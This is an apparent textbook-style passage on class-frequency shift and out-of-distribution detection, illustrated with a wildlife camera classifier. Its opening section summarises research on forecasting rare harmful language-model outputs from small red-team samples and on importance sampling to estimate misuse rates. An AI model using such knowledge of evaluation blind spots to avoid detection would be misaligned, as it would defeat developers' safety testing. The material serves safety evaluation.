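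If a model misbehaves in one of every ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 90% chance of missing it. Repeating the same input many times can help reveal the behaviour, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and an input that produced a harmless reply once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define an input's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment.

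Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability, p, of several hundred test inputs and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory implies that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of inputs with at least a given score falls along a nearly straight line at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer inputs.

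Suppose that one test input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter, and on the straight line it shrinks by a quarter again with every further factor of ten:

| One input in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

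A developer who tested 1,000 inputs would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on language models from Anthropic, using between 100 and 1,000 inputs to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. In tests of misuse, their forecasts for 90,000 inputs based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Over all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were this close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

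Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed piece of text, which takes little computation but ignores other replies with the same meaning. In a smaller test on one model, the researchers generated replies and counted how many showed the behaviour. The method still worked, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Risk can come from many low-risk inputs together as well as from the single worst input. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. With 1,000 test inputs, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

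The forecasts all assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, which drew both sets from the same pool. The method can therefore predict what happens when people send many more inputs of the same kind, but not when they send different kinds. People who want a model to misbehave will change their inputs when an approach fails.

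Estimating small elicitation probabilities takes many samples. If an input produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that 500 attempts won't produce it at all. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, generated replies with the altered model, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

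Suppose the altered model misbehaves in 100 of 500 replies, and each of those 100 replies is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original's estimated rate of misbehaviour is then 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In practice, the likelihood ratio varies between replies, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the altered model differs too much from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore chose the strength of the alteration automatically. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

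They also found that rewording an input without changing its meaning could alter its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording reveals little about the others. They created 25 rewordings of each of 309 inputs, estimated the probabilities for a random 30% of the rewordings, and used these to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same input in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

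### Recovering class frequencies from unlabelled inputs

After release, developers can see which inputs arrive, but they usually don't know the right labels. Suppose the reserve's software flags photographs that may show a serval. In tests on labelled photographs, it flagged 80% of those with servals and 2% of the others. It now flags 590 of 10,000 new photographs, or 5.9%. What share of the new photographs show servals?

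Simply counting the flags gives a poor answer. At the old serval frequency of 1%, the software would flag 2.8% of photographs, and most of those flags would be false alarms. The *confusion-matrix method* corrects for this. If s is the share of servals, then

0.80 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s) = 0.059

and s is 5%. The calculation assumes label shift, so that the software still flags 80% of servals.

With more classes, the test results form a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. Multiplying the matrix by the class frequencies gives the expected share of each label, so developers can invert the matrix to recover the frequencies. *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2020) proves that, with two classes and unlabelled new data, a method of this kind leads to classifiers whose error falls as fast as possible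 as the data grow. The proof assumes that neither class is extremely rare.

The method is sensitive to errors in the matrix. With 10,000 new photographs, chance variation in the number of flags gives the 5% estimate a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. But if the 80% comes from ten labelled servals, the count of eight could easily have been seven or nine, which would have changed the estimate to 5.7% or 4.4%. More unlabelled photographs wouldn't reduce this error.

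The equation can even give an impossible answer. If the software flags only 1% of the new photographs, the estimated serval share is −1.3%. Sipka and colleagues find that negative frequencies are common in practice. They search for the valid frequencies that make the observed labels most likely, instead of inverting the matrix. Together with a well-chosen correction method, this raised accuracy on plant species by 3.4%.

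The other main approach is *expectation–maximisation* (EM), which Saerens and colleagues proposed for this purpose. It uses the classifier's probabilities and repeats two steps:

- correct the probability for every photograph with Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the frequencies;
- average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.

To follow the loop by hand, suppose the software reports only whether it flagged a photograph. At the old frequency of 1%, a flagged photograph has a 29% chance of showing a serval, and an unflagged one has a 0.2% chance. The software flagged 5.9% of the new batch, so the first average is 0.059 × 29% + 0.941 × 0.2%, or about 1.9%.

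| Pass | Serval frequency assumed | Chance if flagged | Chance if not flagged | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 29% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 44% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 55% | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 61% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 65% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

The estimate settles at 5%, the same answer as before. EM can do better than the confusion matrix when the classifier gives a full range of probabilities, because a photograph with a score of 0.9 then counts for more than one with 0.5. It also never produces a negative frequency. However, the probabilities must be well calibrated.

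### Newer estimators

LEIP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, depends less on calibration. It accepts the classifier's most confident labels and counts the classes among them. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects the prediction for each using the current counts, and adds the most likely label to the counts. Finally, it applies the resulting frequencies to every input. LEIP counts only the top label for each input, so a probability can be somewhat wrong without affecting the count.

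They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after artificially changing the class frequencies. The table shows the results for the strongest shift, with 2,500 labelled photographs for calibration and the confusion matrix. The figures are mean squared errors in the ratio of new to old frequencies, multiplied by 1,000. The calibration method in the last column adjusts each class's scores separately.

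| Method | Uncalibrated | Calibrated by class |
|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | 50.1 | – |
| Confusion matrix | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| EM | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 0.8 |

Calibration mattered far more than the choice between EM and LEIP. Without calibration, the confusion matrix was the best of these methods. LEIP's starting point may also cause problems for rare animals, because it undercounts species that the classifier seldom recognises with confidence.

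Better frequency estimates didn't reliably lead to better classification. When Zhang and colleagues used the estimates to correct predictions under the strongest shift, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged across classes) fell considerably. This is to be expected if a classifier always chooses the most likely class, because a class that has become rare will seldom be the most likely. A reserve that cares about servals therefore still needs the low threshold described earlier for a ranger's check.

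EM and LEIP process a batch of inputs at once, but a camera that transmits photographs one by one needs a running estimate. The method in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) updates the estimate after every input and doesn't need to store earlier inputs. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, as the κ formula does, but the pseudo-counts follow the current estimate instead of an even distribution.

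Suppose the current estimate for servals is 5% and is worth 1,000 pseudo-counts. A new photograph with a corrected serval probability of 0.69 raises the estimate by roughly (0.69 − 0.05) ÷ 1,001, or 0.06 percentage points. With 100 pseudo-counts, it would rise by about 0.6 points. With fewer pseudo-counts, the estimate follows a real change sooner but is less accurate, as Hu and Barria show for their method.

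The reported KL divergence from the true frequencies was up to 12% lower than that of earlier methods for the running version, and up to 40% lower for a version that processes a batch. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the running version did worse than an older batch method when the training classes were only mildly uneven. In one such test, its divergence was 0.082, compared with 0.069 for the older method. The accuracy of the corrected classifier was almost identical, at 68.1% and 68.2%, so the running version may still be a good choice for a device with little memory.

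### When the new inputs include an unknown class

These estimators divide all the probability among the classes they know. Suppose no servals pass the cameras this month, but 5% of the photographs show genets, small spotted carnivores that are not on the classifier's list. If the software flags 80% of the genets, the share of flagged photographs is 0.80 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%, or 5.9%. This is the same figure as before, so the confusion-matrix method again gives 5% servals, and EM goes through the same steps to the same wrong answer. More photographs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

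Adding an "unknown" class to the equation doesn't solve the problem, because the developers would also need to know how often the software flags unknown animals, and they have no labelled examples to measure this with.

They can still find a lower bound on the novelty rate, π. Suppose the classifier gives a confident score to 90% of the photographs of each known species, but to only 81% of the new photographs. Known species make up a share 1 − π of the new photographs, so they alone produce confident scores for 0.90 × (1 − π) of the total. That can't be more than 0.81, so π is at least 10%. The bound remains valid if the mix of known species changes, because the 90% applies to each of them. It fails if the known species look different from before, since rain on the lens, for example, could lower the share of confident scores even if no new species appeared.

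The upper end depends on what the new inputs look like to the classifier:

| Share of novel inputs that get a confident score | Novelty rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 81% | 100% |

Every row matches the observed 81% exactly. Wildlife classifiers are often overconfident about unknown species, so the reserve has no good reason to assume the first row is correct.

More detailed scores can raise the lower bound but don't remove the ambiguity. Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied the general problem in novelty detection. Without an assumption about the novel inputs, unlabelled data can give only a lower bound on the novelty rate. The bound equals the true rate if the distribution of novel inputs is not itself a mixture that includes the known distribution. In *open-set label shift*, where a new class appears and the frequencies of the known classes also change, estimating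 the rate requires further assumptions about how separable the classes are.

The reserve can avoid these assumptions by having someone look at the photographs. If a ranger checks 300 chosen at random and 30 show something outside the classifier's list, the estimated novelty rate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Manual checking is much less practical for rare novelties. If the true rate is 0.1%, the ranger has a 74% chance of finding none, and could then conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below 1%.

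## Training a model for frequencies other than the observed ones

Once a reserve has decided which frequencies to assume, the classifier's developers can apply them by adjusting its scores, changing how much each training example counts, or training it for a whole range of possible frequencies. None of these methods can teach the classifier to recognise a species for which it has no photographs.

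### Adjusting the scores

A neural network gives each class a score, called a *logit*. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, choose the class with the highest value of

logit − τ × ln(training frequency)

When τ = 1, this is the Bayes correction described earlier, with equal new frequencies for all classes. If developers know the new frequencies, they can add the logarithm of each class's new frequency to the formula. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes LADE, a method that adjusts logits to the test set's class frequencies.

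The choice between equal and actual frequencies can greatly change a classifier's output. If all other animals are treated as one class, assuming equal frequencies raises the probability that the photograph shows a serval from 0.30 to 0.98. The adjusted classifier labels a photograph "serval" whenever the original probability was above 1%. If servals still make up 1% of photographs, 70% of the photographs that score 0.30 show something else, and the adjusted classifier mislabels all of those.

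Menon and colleagues assume equal frequencies because they want to minimise the *balanced error*, which is the average of the per-class error rates. This measure suits an ecologist who cares as much about servals as about impala, but not one who wants the fewest mistakes overall.

Developers can also make the adjustment during training by adding τ × ln(training frequency) to the logits inside the loss, then using the plain logits for predictions. The reserve has 60 times as many impala photographs as serval photographs. With τ = 1, the serval's score on a serval photograph must therefore exceed the impala's by an extra ln 60, or about 4.1, to reach the same loss as without the adjustment. Adjusting the logits again at prediction would apply the correction twice.

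On iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, adjusting the scores after training reduced the balanced error from 38.7% to 34.0%, and adjusting the loss reduced it to 33.6%. The adjusted loss also helped a larger network trained for longer, reducing its error from 34.4% to 30.1%. Adjusting the scores is a sensible first choice because it works almost as well as adjusting the loss and needs no retraining. However, it can conflict with *outlier exposure*, which trains a classifier to give evenly spread predictions on example outliers.

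### Sampling rare classes more often

Developers can instead show the network rare classes more often. A common rule is to sample each class in proportion to its training frequency raised to a power α. Setting α = 1 keeps the training frequencies, and lowering it to 0 makes all classes equally common.

Suppose 1,000 photographs belong to three classes that make up 90%, 9% and 1%. With α = 0.5, the square roots of these shares are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 1.349, so the rarest class makes up 0.1 ÷ 1.349, or 7.4%, of the photographs drawn in training. The last column of the table assumes that training draws 10,000 photographs in total.

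| α | Common class | Middle class | Rare class | Times each rare photograph appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% | 74 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 333 |

This flattening doesn't fade as data accumulate, unlike the effect of a pseudo-count. A class with a 1% share gets 7.4% whether it has ten photographs or ten million. If the classifier is well calibrated, logit adjustment with τ = 0.5 adjusts its predictions to the same 70/22/7 mix without repeating any photographs.

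Another option is to leave the sampling alone and multiply the loss on each class by a weight. For α = 0.5, the weights are 7.4 for the rare class and 0.78 for the common one. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighting and resampling are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset. In practice, each step uses a small batch. With 32 photographs per batch, 72% of batches contain no example of the rare class, and any example that appears counts 7.4 times as much. Resampling puts two or three rare examples in a typical batch, so the updates are less erratic.

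Li and colleagues compared the methods on translation from English, with 40 to 56 million sentence pairs for the common language and 600,000 for Romanian. Models learned faster with resampling at every setting. But when the frequencies were strongly flattened in the French–Romanian experiment, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. To address this, they flatten the frequencies strongly for the first half of training and return to the original ones for the second half.

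In a test with more languages, this schedule raised scores for the languages with the least data by 3.1 points over proportional sampling on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. Scores for the languages with the most data fell by 0.2 points. Strong flattening throughout training helped the languages with the least data about as much, but those with the most data scored 1.5 points lower than they did with the schedule.

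### When repetition becomes memorisation

In the example above with α = 0, training uses each rare photograph 333 times and each common one about four times. The network may then memorise the ten rare photographs instead of learning to recognise the animal.

Developers of multilingual language models have had this problem on a much larger scale. Two well-known models, XLM-R and mT5, used an α of 0.3, which developers usually express as a "temperature" of 1/α, or 3.33. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *UniMax* that training on a trillion tokens (word pieces) at this setting goes through the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, the smallest language in their collection.

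Among models of three sizes trained with heavy oversampling, the smallest showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, the middle one showed a little, and the largest showed a lot. In a longer run, even the smallest model overfitted. A level of oversampling that looks safe in a short trial on a small model can therefore still cause overfitting in a larger model or a longer run.

Chung and colleagues' alternative, UniMax, divides training as evenly as possible among languages but limits the number of passes over each one. Suppose we apply it to the three classes of photographs, with 3,000 draws and a limit of ten passes. An even split would give each class 1,000 draws, but the rare class has only ten photographs, so it gets 100. Splitting the remaining 2,900 evenly would give the other two classes 1,450 each, but the middle class has only 90 photographs, so it gets 900. The common class gets the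 remaining 2,000. The common, middle and rare classes therefore get 67%, 30% and 3% of the draws. In Chung and colleagues' tests, UniMax did better than temperature sampling, and the benefit persisted in larger models. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) uses a modified version with a limit of six passes.

How many passes are safe depends on what else is in the mix. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, carried out more than 2,000 training runs that combined scarce text, such as 50 million tokens of German, with plentiful English. The number of passes is

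r = scarce data's share of training × total training tokens ÷ unique scarce tokens

If r was too high, the loss on new German text stopped falling and began to rise. The best r grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the usual rule of four passes for models trained on a single source. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the constant supply of fresh English text, which slows overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before overfitting began.

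These figures are for text. The limit for photographs may be lower, particularly if the ten serval pictures come from three or four bursts and already repeat each other.

Small trial runs can also mislead because they change r. If the full run makes 20 passes over the scarce data, a trial a tenth as long makes only two. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) recommends shrinking all the data sources for the trial so that the trial repeats the scarce one as often as the full run will.

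Adding slightly less relevant data may be better than repeating the most relevant data more times. When Sedova and colleagues trained on high-quality web pages, the best 10% of pages eventually gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best 1%, which had to be repeated far more often. Similarly, serval photographs from a neighbouring reserve may help more than another pass over the ten photographs from the reserve itself.

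In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a sudden form of overfitting that appeared while AI agents were trying to improve a small language model. The model had lookup tables with a separate entry for each combination of two or three recent tokens. During the first pass over the training text, the losses on training text and new text fell together. When the text began to repeat, a gap opened between them, and it jumped again at the start of each further pass. The gap was largest after rare combinations and shrank when the researchers switched off the table entries for those combinations.

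Their explanation is that a rare phrase appears in the training text with only some of its possible continuations, and each repetition of the text makes those continuations more probable and the others less probable. To test whether this happens separately for each phrase, they left a random 2% of three-token combinations out of the loss from the second pass onwards. During the second pass, the gap grew by 0.007 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) for these combinations and by about 1.0 nats for comparable ones that stayed in the loss.

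The researchers repeated all the text equally often, so they did not test oversampling, but repetition still harmed predictions for rare combinations most. The effect depended on the lookup tables. Without them, the gap stayed small, and repetition even improved predictions of continuations the model had not seen. A larger corpus also shrank the gap, to 0.22 nats after three passes over about a billion tokens. When the researchers continued training that model for five passes on a small corpus, the gap rose to 2.46 nats, so the risk seems greatest when developers fine-tune on small datasets.

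### Training for the worst mix within bounds

Weights and sampling rates prepare a model for one set of frequencies. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) prepares it for many by choosing the model parameters that minimise

max over Q in 𝒬 of (average loss under Q)

Here 𝒬 is the set of distributions the developers want to prepare for. It often contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, and this distance is called the *radius*.

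Suppose a classifier's average loss is 0.1 on the common class, 0.5 on the middle one and 2.0 on the rare one. If only the class frequencies can change, and the KL divergence measures the distance, the worst mixes are these:

| Radius (bits) | Worst mix | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 / 9 / 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 82 / 12 / 6 | 0.26 |
| 1.1 | 58 / 13 / 29 | 0.70 |
| 6.6 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 2.00 |

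Training on the worst mix lowers the rare class's loss, which changes which mix is worst, so the method keeps updating both the model and the mix. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. The rise in servals from 1% to 5% has a divergence of 0.06 bits, so a radius of 0.1 bits covers it. A radius of 6.6 bits would prepare the reserve's model for a month in which only the rarest animal appears.

The worst-case loss isn't always the right thing to minimise. Suppose the reserve knows only that servals will make up between 1% and 5% of photographs, and must state a probability before seeing the next one. Assuming 5% gives the lowest worst-case log loss, because that is the most even mix allowed and so the hardest to predict. Assuming 2.8% minimises the worst *excess* loss, which is the loss beyond what the reserve would incur if it knew the true frequency. Ordinary DRO minimises the worst-case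 loss, so it can concentrate on conditions that are hard to predict even for the best possible model.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses *group DRO*, in which 𝒬 contains every possible mix of groups that the developers have defined. A group can combine a species with a setting, such as servals photographed away from the fallen log. The loss on a mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the objective becomes the loss on the worst group. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. The developers need to know the group of each training example, but not of deployment inputs.

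### Bounding the error over every diverse mix

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) usually considers distributions close to the training distribution. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) instead consider every distribution whose entropy is at most γ below the maximum, however different it is from the training data. They prove that training on a uniform distribution gives the best guarantee on the average error for every γ.

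This is close to a formal version of Jacob Feldman's advice to lean towards evenness, but the proof relies on the strong assumption that training can reach the same average error on any training distribution. The reserve can't count on this, because making its training data even would mean repeating ten serval photographs hundreds of times. Loukas and colleagues also say that the theorem does not account for sampling error and matters less when developers have information about the deployment inputs.

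The guarantee can be weak, too. If r is the error rate on the even distribution, the average error on any distribution in the set is at most the smaller of

(γ + ln 2) ÷ (−ln r) and r + √(γ ÷ 2)

with γ in nats. Suppose a classifier for 20 species has an error rate of 1% when all species are equally common. A mix with 60% impala has an entropy at least 1.14 nats below the maximum, so the formula guarantees only that the error stays below about 40%.

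Evenly distributed data are rarely available, so Loukas and colleagues give more weight to training photographs that have few similar ones in the dataset. They tested this method on the iWildCam photographs and compared their results with published results for other methods. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Method | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
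| Weighting by species | 42.2 | 26.2 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 |
| Weighting by similarity, basic | 48.1 | 31.5 |
| Weighting by similarity, best variant on new cameras | 49.8 | 35.5 |

The basic version's advantage is well within the variation between runs. The best variant improved more clearly on new cameras, although the researchers tuned several versions to find it. The accuracies they report for these methods are identical on the two sets of cameras, as are the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. Weighting by species and group DRO both did worse than ordinary training, even on a measure that weights rare and common species equally.

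### Why weights lose their force

Weighting can fail because a large network fits all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected networks early in training, but that the effect faded over repeated passes through the data if the network could separate the classes perfectly. Once the loss on every serval photograph is nearly zero, multiplying it by 60 changes little. The log loss never reaches zero, so training continues, but according to theoretical results summarised in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), a network that can fit all its training data eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

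Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO has the same weakness and that stronger *regularisation*, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, can overcome it. They used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify a person's hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table shows the lowest accuracy for any group in new data.

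| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until the data fit | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, until the data fit | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference until the researchers stopped training early. Early stopping without group DRO greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group in the two image datasets, because a network that can't fit everything loses accuracy on rare groups first. Combining the two raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but lowered average accuracy by one to three points. A strong penalty on large network parameters worked about as well as early stopping on the image datasets but didn't help on MultiNLI.

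In a separate comparison, they tuned each method and included a simpler one that samples all groups equally often. The simpler method came close to group DRO on the images, scoring 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI it scored only 64.8%, below ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others.

Later work has narrowed the problem in several ways:

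- *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the failures all occurred with log loss and similar losses, so they don't show that weighting must fail in every network that fits its data.
- *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes earlier work showing that a modified loss remains effective where weights do not. Logit adjustment has a similar advantage, because it changes how far apart the scores must be.
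- Developers can keep most of a trained network and retrain only its last layer on held-out data. The last layer alone usually can't fit everything, so weights matter again. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to a better balance of groups in the held-out data.
- *STaR-DRO* (2026) recommends starting with ordinary training and adding robust weights from the second pass or later, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are really difficult.

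Byrd and Lipton's main complaint still applies to methods that depend on regularisation. Regularisation restores some of the effect of the weights, but there is no rule for how much of it corresponds to the intended frequencies. The reserve would have to tune the amount on held-out photographs with enough servals to measure the result.

### Why fitting a single example can help

Vitaly Feldman (not Jacob Feldman) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a classifier often has to memorise rare examples, although the evidence on repetition might suggest that it never should. By his definition, a model memorises an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong without that training.

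Each class contains many *subpopulations*, such as servals seen from behind or servals in heavy rain. Suppose a model can't recognise a subpopulation until it has seen an example, and one example is enough. If it then fails to fit an example that is the only one of its kind, the expected loss of accuracy equals the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once:

E[f²(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[f(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹]

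Here n is the number of examples, f is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over all subpopulations. The factor f(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once.

As a small case, take 1,000 photographs. Common subpopulations make up 80% of what the cameras record, and two rarer sorts make up the rest:

| Sort | Number of subpopulations | Frequency of each | Expected to appear once | Combined frequency of those |
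|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 100 | 0.1% | 37 | 3.7% |
| Outlier | 10,000 | 0.001% | 99 | 0.1% |

A model that fits none of these 136 singletons loses 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.028 points for each. Nearly all of the loss comes from the atypical ones, but a single photograph isn't enough to distinguish an atypical example from an outlier, so the model has to fit the outliers as well to avoid the loss. If all the singletons were outliers, ignoring them would lower accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

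The Good–Turing formula gives the same figure without requiring the frequencies. About 19 subpopulations should appear exactly twice, so the estimate is 2 × 19 ÷ 1,000, or 3.8%. In the reserve's sample, the ten species seen once have an estimated combined frequency of 0.8%, so a classifier that failed to fit their photographs would lose up to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

The argument depends on how many subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. In Vitaly Feldman's example, 50,000 subpopulations follow Zipf's law, and about 17% of 50,000 training examples are singletons, the only examples from their subpopulations. A model that doesn't fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy. An uneven distribution isn't necessary. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) gives a case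 with n equally common subpopulations, about 37% of which appear once in a sample of n. But *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) notes that when the frequencies have no heavy tail, failing to memorise singletons does little harm.

Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. The memorised examples were a mixture of outliers, labelling mistakes and correctly labelled but unusual pictures. Removing them from training reduced accuracy considerably. Feldman and Zhang also found pairs of similar, unusual images, with one image in the training set and the other in the test set. Removing the training image made the network fail on the matching test image but had little effect on others.

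Wrong labels weaken the case for memorising. If a mislabelled serval resembles many correctly labelled ones, the model should classify it as a serval. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

This argument is compatible with the evidence against heavy repetition. It supports fitting the label of an unusual photograph, which may take only a few passes, but not showing the photograph 333 times. It also depends on the one example representing the rest of its subpopulation well. The label of a serval photograph usually applies to similar pictures because the photograph has one correct species. But a rare phrase can continue in many ways, and a language model that gives nearly all the probability to the continuation it has seen will predict the others badly.

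### Choosing a method

| What the developers know | What to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The new frequencies | Ordinary training, then logit adjustment with the new frequencies | Poorly calibrated probabilities, or animals that look different from before |
| Bounds on the frequencies | DRO over the mixes within those bounds, with strong regularisation | Bounds so wide that the model prepares for implausible mixes |
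| Nothing about the frequencies | Ordinary training, then logit adjustment with equal frequencies | More false reports of rare species if they turn out to be rare after all |

If the developers can say how likely the mixes within their bounds are, they can use the average mix described earlier instead of DRO. If the network has learned so little about a rare species that adjusting its scores won't help, they can oversample that species, with a limit on the number of passes. Whichever method they choose, ordinary training is worth keeping as a comparison, since it did better than two of the alternatives on wildlife photographs.

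A reserve that starts by assuming equal frequencies should store the unadjusted logits. Once rangers have checked a random sample of new photographs, the developers can estimate the frequencies from that sample and use them to correct the earlier predictions without retraining.

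## How detectors of unusual inputs work, and what they measure

The reserve can add a detector to catch trucks and other inputs outside the classifier's categories. The detector scores how unusual each photograph looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors base the score on the classifier's confidence, on the distance between the photograph and the training examples, or on how probable the photograph is under a model of the training data.

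Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's performance. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector scores a random out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *FPR@95* is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones, so lower is better.

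### Confidence

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. It is called the *maximum softmax probability* because softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, trace the idea to an earlier finding that networks tend to be less confident about images from unknown classes. A low maximum is therefore a reason to flag the input as unusual.

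The *energy score* uses the logits before softmax divides them by their total. Apart from a minus sign, it is

ln(e^logit₁ + e^logit₂ + …)

If this number is low, the photograph matches none of the classes well.

Suppose the reserve's classifier knew only three animals and produced these logits:

| Photograph | Impala | Serval | Warthog | Highest probability | Log of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
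| Clear serval | 2 | 6 | 1 | 97.6% | 6.0 |
| Blurred serval | 2 | 3 | 1 | 66.5% | 3.4 |
| Truck in fog | −4 | 1 | −5 | 99.1% | 1.0 |
| Mud-spattered truck | 1 | 7 | 0 | 99.7% | 7.0 |

The classifier is more confident that the trucks are servals than about either real serval. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The truck in fog is a poor match for every animal, but its serval logit is five points above the next highest, which gives a confidence of 99.1%. An alarm for confidence below 90% would flag the blurred serval and miss both trucks.

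The energy score flags the truck in fog because the logits for that image are low overall. It misses the muddy truck, whose spots raise the serval logit higher than a real serval would.

Diers and Pigorsch look for unusual patterns in all of the classifier's probabilities, not just the highest. They report better detection than with earlier methods, especially when the classifier is inaccurate. But the three probabilities for the truck in fog are 0.7%, 99.1% and 0.2%, which would be unremarkable for a very clear serval, so no method that uses only the probabilities could distinguish the two.

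### Distance

Before a network calculates its logits, it reduces a photograph to a list of numbers called *features*. A detector can measure how far these are from the features of the training photographs. The *Mahalanobis distance* from a class is the square root of

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f stands for the photograph's features, μ for the class average, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. The detector calculates the distance for every class and uses the smallest.

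Dividing by Σ adjusts for some features varying more than others. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A photograph that differs from the serval average by 3 units in only the first feature is 1.5 standard deviations away, which is common. One that differs by 3 units in only the second is 6 standard deviations away, which is very unusual.

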